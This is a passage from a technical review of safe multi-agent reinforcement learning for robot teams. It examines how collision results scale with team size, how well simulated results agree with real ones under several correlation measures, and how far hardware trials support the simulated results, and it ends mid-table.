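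A policy trained with three agents works at all with 96, which is impressive, but Du and colleagues count a run as a success if all agents reach their goals, even if they collide on the way. The training limit corresponds to two collisions per 200 steps, so a result of "fewer than five" could be within the limit or more than twice as high. Five collisions per agent would total 480 per episode across the team, or 240 if every collision involved two agents and counted for both, and an operator could not accept anything near that.

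The arena also grew with the team. Its sides were 4√(n/3) units long for n agents, so each agent always had about 5.3 square units. The experiment therefore tests a larger arena with the same crowding. If each agent meets others about as often as before, its own collision rate should stay roughly constant while the team's total grows in proportion to n.

Some methods comply less well as teams grow, even when crowding stays constant. Du and colleagues also trained and tested separate teams of three, six and nine agents. Their table seems to list team totals, since they state that SS-MARL met its limit with nine agents at a cost of 7.00. If so, SS-MARL had 0.7 to 0.8 collisions per agent at every team size. A version of MACPO with memory and a shared network had 2.6, 3.9 and 4.2, so it exceeded the limit by more as the team grew.

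The SS-MARL team trained with nine agents reached all its goals in 3 percent of tests, far less often than the policy trained with three agents and tested with 96. The nine-agent team's episodes were half as long, which may explain part of the difference. Training with a small team may also be easier.

### More robots on the same floor

A warehouse usually adds robots without adding floor space. Going from 20 robots to 40 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780. If collisions were proportional to pairs, the fleet would have about four times as many collisions, and each robot about twice as many. Congestion could increase collisions further, because robots would have less room to avoid one another.

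Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, trained policies with three agents on six simulated tasks, some with ground vehicles and some with drones. They then ran the policies with up to 21 agents on a map of the same size, which raised the number of pairs of agents from 3 to as many as 210. Their method kept its safe rate near 100 percent, while the baselines, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, became much less safe as the number of agents grew.

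However, a fixed controller, rather than a learned one, keeps the robots apart. Every eight steps, a learned planner gives each robot a nearby target. The controller steers towards that target and adjusts any movement that would bring the robot too close to something else. Guo and colleagues measured what each part contributes in a task where the robots spread out over several goals. With three robots heading straight for their goals, 32.2 percent of robots stayed safe. The fixed controller raised this to 97.6 percent, and adding the learned planner raised it to 99.8 percent. The planner mainly helped more robots arrive safely, raising that share from 49 to 87 percent. The result with 21 agents is therefore good evidence that a well-designed distance rule works in a crowd, but much weaker evidence that learned safety does.

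The safe rate also counts individual robots, so with 21 robots the share of episodes with a violation could be up to 21 times the share of unsafe robots.

Guo and colleagues prove that the controller prevents all collisions under certain assumptions, and they explain why a few violations remain. Two of their reasons matter more in a crowd. Each robot considers only its nearest neighbours, three in these experiments, and a robot moving in a plane can satisfy at most two distance limits exactly at once. The guarantee therefore does not cover a robot with others close on three sides, as might happen at a busy packing station.

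The proof also assumes that every robot runs the same controller. For two robots approaching each other at a relative speed v, the controller allows a braking distance of v²/(4a), where a is the strongest braking of one robot. This distance is enough only if both robots brake. If the other machine keeps going, the robot needs v²/(2a), twice as much. At a closing speed of 2 metres per second and braking of 1 metre per second squared, that is 2 metres instead of 1, plus a small fixed margin that the controller adds in both cases. A robot that avoids collisions with robots running the same controller could therefore hit a forklift that does not give way.

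### Private conventions

Learned policies can depend on their partners in less visible ways. Agents that train together often settle on a convention, a habit that works only because everyone follows it. One fleet might learn to keep right in the aisles and another to keep left. Either habit prevents collisions within its own fleet, but in a mixed fleet, agents with different habits would meet head-on.

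Tessera and colleagues (2025) studied conventions with a simple game for four simulated agents. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts the others' actions, and the team earns reward for correct predictions. Each agent can see its two neighbours' previous actions. Agents with memory earned 9.97 on average over ten training runs. Agents with neither memory nor observations earned 9.23, because they had learned fixed habits that made them easy to predict.

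The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with others that followed fixed rules. The reward of the agents with memory fell from 9.97 to 4.80, hardly better than the 4.62 of those without memory or observations. The agents with memory had always been able to observe their partners, but training had never required them to rely on those observations.

A natural way to look for such conventions is cross-play, which means pairing agents from separate training runs. Suppose a researcher trains k fleets with different seeds. Let C(i, j) be the expected cost when half the robots come from run i and half from run j. The usual benchmark score averages only the cases in which i equals j. The cost of unfamiliarity is:

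cross-play gap = average of C(i, j) over i ≠ j − average of C(i, i)

Cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs, can form 45 mixed fleets from ten runs without further training. These fleets would show whether safety depends on agents having trained together, though the 45 results would not be independent because each run appears in nine fleets. Cross-play still understates the variety of real partners, because all the agents come from the same algorithm and simulator.

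The prediction game measured only reward, and a fall in reward does not show how the number of collisions would change. Two robots that were not trained together might both wait at a crossing and lose time, or both go and collide. Reward might fall by the same amount in either case, so an operator also needs cross-play results for constraint violations. The same applies when robots work around people, who have their own habits about who gives way. A high delivery rate would not show how often the robots came too close to staff.

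Researchers can also look for warning signs without testing agents with new partners. In a 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues measured how well one agent's action predicts a teammate's action at the same moment, after accounting for what both can see. A strong link may indicate a convention, although it can also come from a sensible division of roles. They also measured whether an agent's past behaviour helps predict what its teammate does next, which would suggest that the teammate is responding to it. In many scenarios, agents coordinated more through habitual simultaneous actions than by responding to each other's past behaviour.

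### Whether varied training solves the problem

Supporters of broad benchmarks can reply that these failures come from narrow training. If agents train on many layouts and with many partners, memorised schedules and private habits should stop working, and the agents should learn to observe and respond instead.

Good evidence supports part of this. Randomised battles eliminated the open-loop policies in SMACv2. In the prediction game, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, starting at a random point each time. Agents with memory learned to recognise and predict the cycles, while agents without observations failed. The same networks that had relied on habits learned to use their observations once the task required it.

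But both experiments drew training and test conditions from the same source. SMACv2 uses the same probabilities for soldier types in training and testing, and still uses the game's built-in opponent. The cycling partners were also of one kind in both training and testing. These results show that variety helps with new examples of what the designers varied, but leave open whether it helps with a fleet twice the size or a partner that follows different rules. They also concern wins and rewards, not violations.

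SS-MARL provides some evidence about violations. Du and colleagues randomised the positions of agents, goals and obstacles, and the policy then worked in much larger teams. They also applied it, without retraining, to tasks in which agents form a ring or a line. Pictures of those runs with 3, 6 and 12 agents suggest that the behaviour transfers, but do not give a collision rate.

Popular cooperative benchmarks also still offer limited variety, with either one fixed layout or a small hand-made set (*Certifying cooperation*, 2026). Newer suites can be broad without testing safety. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) offer *GCMRBench*, a set of 22 tasks for pairs of simulated robot arms, as an alternative to games. They mainly measure success rate, and they acknowledge that the tasks may not be random enough.

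Ellis and colleagues recommend testing on several benchmarks where possible, which makes it harder to overfit to one benchmark's quirks. Authors should fix the list of tasks before they see any results, because otherwise they could still choose tasks that favour their method. They should also report compliance for each task separately, because an average can hide large differences. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, the variant that counts the worst violation under the simple rule had 74.4 percent clean episodes on one task and 2.6 percent on another, which average to 38.5 percent.

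## How the agreement between simulation and reality is measured

A gain that holds for new tasks and new teammates in simulation may still disappear on real machines. Researchers can check for this with paired trials, running the same policy from the same starting conditions once in simulation and once in reality. They repeat this for several policies, then use a statistic to summarise how well the policies' simulated scores agree with their real ones. Most published studies that do this use a single robot and score how often it completes its task, so they are indirect evidence for a fleet that must avoid collisions.

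### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a researcher tests three policies and records these success rates.

| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The simulator correctly ranks A first, but it puts C ahead of B.

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. It shows how closely the points would follow a straight line if the researcher plotted the real scores against the simulated ones:

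r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are policy i's simulated and real scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, about 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. In the example, the numerator is 0.053 and the denominator is 0.064, so r is about 0.84. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) named this figure the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC) when each point is a policy tested in both settings.

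The Spearman rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's real and simulated ranks and n is the number of policies. B and C are each one place out, so ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5.

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) proposed the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV), a measure that also takes into account how much each ranking mistake matters.

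1. For each pair of policies, check whether the simulator puts them in the right order. If it does not, the penalty for that pair is the difference between their real scores.
2. For each policy, take the largest penalty among all the pairs it belongs to.
3. Average these over the policies.

An MMRV of 0 means every pair is in the right order. In the example, the penalty is 0 for A and 0.1 each for B and C, so the MMRV is 0.2/3, or about 0.07.

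A researcher who used this simulator to choose between B and C would pick the worse one, despite the Pearson correlation of 0.84. The MMRV is low because this mistake would reduce the real success rate by only 10 percentage points. If C's real success rate were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the reduction would be 50 points. The Spearman correlation would still be 0.5, but the MMRV would rise to 0.33 and the Pearson correlation would fall to 0.54.

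Li and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on the Pearson correlation alone. It falls when the relationship is curved, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly. If all the policies have similar real scores, small chance differences can also change it drastically.

None of these measures is very informative with only a few policies. A simulator that ranked three policies at random would get a Spearman correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. With five policies, it would get 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time.

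### A simulated robot that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues carried out the founding study with a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. The robot had to drive to a given point in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, using its camera to avoid cardboard obstacles. The researchers scanned the room in three dimensions and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. They tested nine policies they had trained in Habitat with different sensors and settings. They ran each policy on five trips in each of three obstacle layouts, three times per trip. This gave 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 matching simulated ones.

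The first comparison used essentially the same simulator settings as a 2019 navigation contest run entirely in the Habitat simulator. The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) for success rate was only 0.18. Eight of the nine policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. For a score that also rewards short paths, the SRCC was higher, at 0.603, but the simulated results still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

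One cause was that a simulated robot in Habitat slid along a wall when it hit one, instead of stopping. Policies learned to cut corners by pressing against obstacles, and the simulator recorded the resulting movement as a straight line, even where that line passed through a wall. The real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact, so these shortcuts failed.

The researchers then tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Simulation matched reality best with sliding off and no movement error. The SRCC rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the number of misordered pairs fell from nine to five. The average difference between simulated and real path scores fell from 0.14 to 0.05. Turning sliding off lowered the simulated score of one policy trained with sliding from 0.80 to 0.44, compared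 with its real score of 0.58.

The improvement is large, but the tuned figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat, because the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations using the same nine policies. With only nine policies, the correlation of 0.844 is also very uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.41 to 0.97.

This study is closer to safe MARL than most later ones because its policies learned by trial and error in the same simulator where they were tested. A policy trained this way can learn to exploit any simulator fault that increases its reward. In a warehouse benchmark, robots might learn to scrape past one another if contact slowed them less than in reality. A penalty for contact would discourage this, but only if the simulator registered the scrape as contact.

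Even the number of simulated collisions may depend on the simulator's collision-handling setting and on how contact is defined. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written directions, is designed to test how much these two choices change collision results in Habitat. It labels a run a "dirty success" if the robot reaches its goal but collides on the way.

### Robot arms in 2026

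Recent studies mostly concern manipulation, in which a robot arm handles objects. Many of the policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so they are less likely to have learned to exploit a simulator's faults than policies trained in that simulator to maximize reward.

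Some reported correlations are very high. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on three tasks with a two-armed robot, at four levels of difficulty ranging from familiar scenes and objects to new scenes with new objects. With 100 simulated and 20 real trials per configuration, the Pearson correlation was 0.91. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 for five types of policy on seven tasks, some using one arm and others two.

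Other results show much weaker agreement. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, which uses a neural network to estimate from video how far a robot has got through its task. The paper compares nine models on RoboDojo, a benchmark with both simulated and real tasks. The Spearman correlation between simulated and real results was 0.58 for success rate but only 0.18 for the furthest progress the robot made.

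*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with the same robot arm. It covers five policies and nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The trials varied the scene's appearance, layout, instruction wording or objects. The table gives averages over these changes, except that the SIMPLER tests did not include new objects.

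| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies in it | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

The averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the wording changed, but its ranking had a Spearman correlation of zero with the real-world ranking when the scene's appearance changed. With new objects, its Pearson correlation was 0.81 and its Spearman correlation was 0.5, nearly the same values as in the three-policy example.

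Li and colleagues built the SIMPLER simulator when they proposed MMRV, and they reported a strong correlation for the robots and policies they tested in 2024. In 2026, with newer policies and other tasks, SIMPLER had the weakest average agreement of the three simulators. A correlation measured for a simulator with particular policies and tasks may therefore not hold for other policies and tasks.

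### Why the correlations differ so much

Building the simulated scene from the real one probably improves the agreement. Lu and colleagues reconstructed scenes from panoramic photographs of the real rooms, and Ranawaka and colleagues used a single video of each scene. The match is looser in RoboDojo, where the simulated and real tasks have comparable goals. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, replace the physics simulator with a model trained on real robot footage to predict the next video frame, and also report a strong correlation.

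Building a test scene from a real one does not guarantee close agreement, though. Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same evaluation with PolaRiS, an earlier system that also builds its scenes this way, and its Pearson correlation was more than 0.59 lower than theirs. Reconstruction quality also matters. When Kadian and colleagues removed 5 percent of the triangles in their scan of a room, the SRCC fell by 23 percent.

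Contact is another likely cause. On the six tasks that RoboDojo tests both in simulation and in reality, Liu and colleagues found that progress fell most from simulation to reality when the robot had to align things precisely or handle complex contact, such as inserting tubes and hanging mugs. Progress fell less on more forgiving tasks such as stacking bowls, and on average the models got further in reality than in simulation when filling a pen holder. This is a bad sign for safety benchmarks, because many safety costs depend on exactly when and how hard two things touch.

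The low RoboDojo correlations may also reflect how rarely the models succeeded. Eight of the nine had real success rates below 5 percent. If most models had about 170 real runs, as the published percentages suggest, those at 1.8 percent succeeded three times and those at 2.4 percent succeeded four times. One lucky run could change the ranking, so it would have been hard to reproduce even with a perfect simulator.

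The measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. The same RoboDojo success rates give a Spearman correlation of 0.58 but a Pearson correlation of about 0.71. The Pearson correlation is higher mostly because one model, π0.5, did far better than the others in both simulation and reality. Among the remaining eight models, it is only about 0.19.

The choice of data points can also raise a correlation. Lu and colleagues plotted each of four policies at every level of difficulty, giving 16 points. New scenes and objects are likely to be harder in both simulation and reality, and this shared trend would raise the correlation even if the simulator ranked the policies badly within each level. Lu and colleagues report that the rankings were consistent, but the correlation of 0.91 does not show this by itself.

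### Correlating violations instead of success

A high correlation between simulation and reality for task success does not imply a high correlation for violations. Dropping an object (a task failure) and knocking over the one beside it (a violation) may depend on different parts of the physics, and a simulator can model one part accurately and the other poorly.

*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation with reality on a single robot arm. Three policies had to retrieve an object from among crowded tableware and open a drawer, without toppling or dropping anything. The researchers tested each policy in four settings, some with changed objects or positions, and ran each of the twelve combinations 30 times in simulation and 30 times in reality.

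The Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for safe success (success without a violation), and 0.09 for the violation rate. In six cases the simulated violation rates ranked one policy above another, and the real rates gave the same order in only two of them.

Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation "predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is". However, the ranking that carried over perfectly was by safe success, which depends heavily on competence. Suppose policy A completes 80 percent of its tasks and breaks a rule in 10 percent of those, while policy B completes 30 percent and breaks a rule in 20 percent of those. Their safe success rates are 72 and 24 percent. If a simulator wrongly swapped the 10 and 20 percent figures, it would still put A well ahead, by 64 percent to 27. A simulator can therefore predict safe success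 well without predicting violations.

The correlation of 0.09 does not prove that simulated violations are useless as a guide, either. With twelve combinations, the approximate 95 percent interval runs from −0.5 to 0.6, and the true range is probably wider because the combinations share only three policies. Thirty runs also measure a violation rate poorly. If the true rate is 10 percent, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points. If the true rates varied between combinations by about the same amount, even a perfect simulator would show a correlation of only about 0.5:

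expected correlation ≈ variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance from chance) = 5.5² / (5.5² + 5.5²) = 0.5

Differences in measurement could have lowered the correlation further. In simulation, an automatic monitor with access to the exact state identified violations, while a human operator judged them on the real robot. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately.

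The simulator did not predict how often failures would happen, but it did give some information about how policies fail in reality. For example, one policy sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and in reality.

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no other study that correlated simulated with real violation rates, and none that did so for a team of robots. The search was narrow, so such studies may exist. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots and other physical systems, lists even the general relationship between simulated and real results among five quantities that current reports rarely state.

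### High correlation with the wrong violation rate

The Pearson correlation, the Spearman correlation and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) can all be perfect even when the simulated violation rates are far too low. Suppose three warehouse fleets have violations in 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 percent of simulated hours, but in 1, 2 and 3 percent of real hours. Both correlations are exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, yet each fleet's real violation rate is ten times its simulated rate.

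MMRV is also weak for rare violations because it measures mistakes by absolute differences. If one fleet has violations in 0.1 percent of real hours and another in 1 percent, and the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, the MMRV is only 0.009. That is half the value Ranawaka and colleagues report as evidence of strong agreement on task success, but here following the simulator's ranking would mean choosing a fleet with ten times as many violations. The ratio between the rates would be more informative for rare events.

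An operator could try to correct the simulated rates. Multiplying them by ten would work in the example with three fleets, and methods such as SureSim use paired trials to make such corrections more rigorously. But the operator would need real trials to find the factor, and could not assume that it applied to a new training method or a different floor. With real violation rates of around 1 percent, measuring the factor accurately would also take thousands of real hours.

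### When no policy has a violation in simulation

If every policy has a simulated violation rate of zero, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real rates is undefined, because every term (xᵢ − x̄) is zero and the formula gives 0/0. The Spearman correlation is also undefined, because all the policies share the same simulated rank.

MMRV still produces a number, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose the real violation rates of three policies are 1, 5 and 20 percent. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a simulator that scores all three equally gets an MMRV of 0.113. Using the shares of runs without a violation instead (99, 95 and 80 percent) gives an MMRV of 0.077. The information is the same, but the results differ because the formula treats ties differently depending on which policy has the higher score.

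In the main simulated tests by Peng and colleagues, no policy had a violation on the crowded-tableware tasks, so those results could not show which policy was most likely to knock something over in reality. The same problem could easily affect safe MARL, since MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both had costs at or near zero in their original tests. Paired trials on those tasks could still measure how often each method failed in reality, but the simulated costs would give almost no basis for predicting which would fail more.

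A simulated violation rate of zero may also just mean that the test was too short. Thirty runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5 percent, so policies that all score zero may still differ considerably. More simulated runs might reveal the differences. Harder scenes or a graded measure, such as the smallest distance between two robots, might also reveal them, but paired trials would have to show that results from either one predict real violations.

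Researchers can also compare situations instead of policies. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to search for scenarios worth testing with one self-driving car, then ran selected ones with the real car on a test track. Their results supported the idea that simulation can identify useful track tests. A warehouse operator could similarly find the crossings and traffic patterns where simulated robots come closest to colliding, and spend the limited hours of real testing there. Because these tests would concentrate on difficult situations, the operator could not use their violation rate to estimate the rate in ordinary operation without also knowing how often each situation occurs.

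## What learned multi-robot policies did on real hardware

Several research groups have trained multi-robot policies in simulation and then run them on physical robots without further training. In *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization in Real Robot Control*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) noted that few studies had tried safe MARL algorithms in the real world, and added their own real-robot experiments. The trials from 2025 and 2026 mostly used two to seven robots at a time, and nearly all of the new methods completed them without a collision. But in several of these trials a safety filter could change the learned policy's actions before they reached the motors, and most of the papers reported too few trials, or too little detail about them, to show that collisions are rare.

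### 160 runs on the Robotarium

The Robotarium is a public testbed of up to 20 small wheeled robots that researchers can use remotely. *JaxRobotarium* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a fast simulator of it and compared four algorithms: MAPPO, QMIX, IPPO (a relative of MAPPO that trains each agent using only what that agent observes) and PQN (a newer method that, like QMIX, learns to predict future reward). None of the four has a cost limit, so the comparison tested ordinary MARL. The eight tasks used three or four robots each and lasted 70 or 100 steps.

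The researchers trained five policies for each pair of algorithm and task, then ran the best one five times on the real robots, for a total of 160 runs. The table gives the average result in simulation, then on hardware. Higher values are better except for material left.

| Task and measure | PQN | QMIX | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Transport, success rate | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
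| Discovery, landmarks tagged | 5.0 → 4.6 | 4.8 → 5.0 | 4.6 → 4.6 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Material Transport, material left | 68.3 → 66.3 | 10.9 → 5.5 | 37.2 → 35.7 | 26.7 → 12.4 |
| Warehouse, deliveries | 1.2 → 1.6 | 2.2 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 0.8 |
| Navigation, success rate | 0.0 → 0.2 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Foraging, resources collected | 1.2 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 1.2 → 2.0 |
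| Predator Prey, tags | 4.4 → 1.4 | 0.4 → 3.6 | 1.4 → 0.6 | 5.2 → 3.8 |
| Continuous-RWARE, shelves delivered | 1.0 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 6.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Most pairs of algorithm and task did about as well on hardware as in simulation. The largest differences were for PQN and QMIX on Predator Prey, where three robots chase a more agile prey, and for QMIX on Continuous-RWARE, where three robots fetch requested shelves. QMIX did much better on the real robots than in simulation on both tasks. On Predator Prey, it came last of the four algorithms in simulation but a close second on hardware, so choosing between PQN and QMIX by their simulated scores would have meant picking PQN, which did worse on the real robots.

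Each figure comes from five runs, and each of these three differences is about two standard errors or slightly less, so chance could explain any one of them. The Continuous-RWARE result is especially doubtful. When Jain and colleagues ran all five QMIX policies for 100 simulated episodes each, the robots delivered 3.6 shelves on average, compared with 0.8 in the table's five simulated runs, which may have been unlucky. For QMIX on Predator Prey, the longer simulated average was 0.6 tags, close to the 0.4 in the table.

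The researchers then added random noise to the robots' actions during training. They tested PQN and QMIX on Predator Prey with 15 runs per figure, five from each of three starting positions.

| Training | PQN tags, simulated → real | QMIX tags, simulated → real |
|---|---|---|
| Without action noise | 3.0 → 1.6 | 0.3 → 2.6 |
| With action noise | 6.7 → 4.7 | 1.7 → 1.8 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that noise can reduce the gap between simulation and hardware for both algorithms. For QMIX the gap almost disappeared. For PQN it grew from 1.4 tags to 2.0, although the real robots achieved 70 percent of the simulated score, up from 53 percent. Noise also made the simulation and hardware rankings agree. PQN was better than QMIX in simulation with or without noise, but it was better on hardware only with noise.

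The paper reports zero collisions for every algorithm on every task, in simulation and on hardware. A barrier certificate (a safety filter that adjusts the robots' speeds to keep them apart) was active in all eight tasks, and the reward included no penalty for collisions, so the policies had no direct incentive to learn to avoid them. This result is evidence that the filter worked in short runs with three or four robots, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the learned policies, and we can't use it to tell which algorithm is safest.

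### Why an accurate simulation of one robot may not be enough

Jain and colleagues watched the runs that diverged and found moments when a small difference in position greatly changed what happened next. The prey in Predator Prey follows a fixed rule of moving away from the closest robot. If two robots are almost equally close, a few centimetres decide which way it runs. All three robots then chase it in a different direction, and the simulated and real runs have little in common from then on. In the older tasks, the robots mostly deal with things that stay still, so a small error usually remains small. The researchers conclude that a simulator can be accurate for single robots and still be inaccurate for several.

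The same could happen at a warehouse crossing. Suppose that in simulation robot 3 arrives after 10.0 seconds and robot 7 after 10.1 seconds, and whichever arrives first goes first. If the real robot 3 takes 2 percent longer, it arrives after 10.2 seconds and robot 7 goes first. This also changes everything that depends on their order, such as which robot reaches the next crossing first. An engineer who tested robot 3 alone would find only a 2 percent error and might reasonably call the simulator accurate.

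This explanation is plausible, but it is based on observing runs. The paper does not compare one robot with several on the same task, which would show how much of the gap comes from interaction between robots.

Some multi-robot policies also transfer well to hardware. In *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (2026), a quadrotor searched for targets and a ground robot collected them, and each of two policies succeeded in all eight real runs. On a separate pressure-plate task, one policy failed in one of its four real runs, in a way the researchers had already seen in simulation. These trials measured task success, not constraint compliance, and a flying robot and a driving robot have few chances to get in each other's way.

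### Two robot arms and a missing part

A simulated team can satisfy a constraint as coded and still violate the requirement behind it. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, Luo, Chen and Liu (2026) trained two robot arms to lift an industrial component together. They tested a single policy that controlled both arms and a separate policy for each arm. The reward depended on the component's height and how level it stayed.

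If the arms pull apart or push together too hard, they can damage a real component. In the simulator the component would merely slip. The researchers therefore ended a training episode whenever

|dₜ − d₀| > δ

where dₜ is the distance between the two grippers at step t, d₀ is the distance when they first take hold, and δ is the limit, initially 2 centimetres. In simulation this kept the force at the end of each arm below 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3-kilogram object.

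When Luo and colleagues moved to the real arms, they found that the simulator's gripper model left out a part called the coupler. The real grippers therefore had a different shape, and a policy that stayed within 2 centimetres could still squeeze too hard.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the force grows in proportion to how far the grippers press in, at 15 newtons per centimetre. In simulation, 2 centimetres gives 30 newtons. If the missing part puts the real grippers 1 centimetre further in than the software assumes, the same policy presses in by 3 centimetres and the force is 45 newtons. Lowering the limit to 1 centimetre brings it back to 30. (These figures for stiffness and offset are invented, since the paper gives neither.)

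Luo and colleagues made the same kind of correction by training the existing policies for another 200,000 steps with limits of 1.5 and 1 centimetre. The real arms then lifted the component in about 24 seconds with no squeezing or tearing, under both the shared policy and the separate ones. However, they do not report the number of lifts, or the force on the real arms before or after the change. They say excessive squeezing could happen under the old limit, but do not report a lift in which it did. Only a force measurement could show whether the tighter limit is more cautious than necessary or not cautious enough.

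A benchmark that counted breaches of the 2-centimetre rule would have given the original policy a perfect safety score. More seeds and test episodes would not have revealed the problem, because every simulated run used the same incomplete model of the gripper. The warehouse could have a similar problem if the simulator models each robot as 80 centimetres wide but the real ones carry pallets 120 centimetres wide. Two robots that pass 30 centimetres apart in simulation could then hit each other's pallets in reality.

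### Cars, wheeled robots and drones

Four other studies tested whether real robots stayed out of each other's way.

- Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, drove one-tenth-scale cars around a three-lane miniature highway and a two-lane oval, with up to two obstacles. The cars share what they observe over Wi-Fi. The full method, RSR-RSMARL, trains them with delayed messages and adds a safety filter.
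- Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, sent four TurtleBot3 robots, which are small two-wheeled machines with laser scanners, through a narrow corridor to their targets. A filter replaces any action that the scanner data suggest is unsafe.
- Du and colleagues tested SS-MARL, their graph-based method for teams of any size, on miniature vehicles with Mecanum wheels, which allow a vehicle to drive sideways.
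- Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, flew small Crazyflie drones through a narrow corridor, and in a second task had two drones keep a moving drone in sight. Their method, Def-MARL, aims for no violations at all.

| Study | Robots | Hardware trials | Safety filter | Violations | Hardware baselines | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
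| Smith and colleagues | Cars | Not stated | Yes | 0 | Four other learned versions, with 4 to 20 collisions each | Number of cars and trials |
| Xiao and colleagues | 4 wheeled robots | Not stated | Yes | 0 | None | Number of trials |
| Du and colleagues | 3 and 6 vehicles | 2 | No | 0 | None | Repeated runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 and 7 drones (corridor), 2 drones (inspection) | 16 and 9, 16 | No | 0 | Model predictive control | Other learned policies |

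The drone trials are the strongest evidence that a learned policy can keep a real team safe without a filter. They were also hard enough to expose unsafe behaviour in the baseline, model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of how the drones move. When each drone planned separately with this method, the team stayed safe in only 7 of the 16 inspection trials. In the others, drones entered one another's safety radius, which is larger than the drone itself, but did not physically collide.

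Even so, 41 clean trials are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 7 percent. They also can't show whether Def-MARL is safer in reality than in simulation. In a simulated corridor with three agents, 97.9 percent of agents stayed safe. At that rate, between 2.1 and 6.3 percent of real trials with three drones would contain a violation, and the chance of all 16 being clean would be between 35 and 71 percent.

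The choice of baselines is a bigger limitation for judging benchmark gains. In simulation, Def-MARL combined safety and task performance better than MAPPO-Lagrangian and another learned method did. Zhang and colleagues gave that result as their reason for leaving learned baselines out of the hardware tests, so the drone tests don't show whether the simulated advantage over those methods carries over to hardware.

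Du and colleagues also had no collisions in their two runs, but that result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 78 percent. The test also avoided many real-world difficulties. A motion-capture system supplied the vehicles' true positions. The policy controlled a simplified simulation of each vehicle, and the real vehicle then followed the simulated path. The real paths almost matched the simulated ones, which shows that the tracking controllers worked well at this scale.

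The filter probably accounts for much of the four TurtleBot3 robots' success. In simulation, Xiao and colleagues recorded no collisions in 100 trials with the filter at any of three target distances, but collisions in 31 to 45 percent of trials without it.

### A ranking of collisions that changed

Only the car study reports different collision counts for several learned methods both in simulation and on hardware. The hardware counts in the table are sums of the reported counts over both tracks and all numbers of obstacles. The simulated counts cover 50 episodes with messages delayed by two steps.

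| Method | Simulated collisions | Hardware collisions |
|---|---|---|
| RSR-RSMARL, trained with a fixed delay | 2 | 0 |
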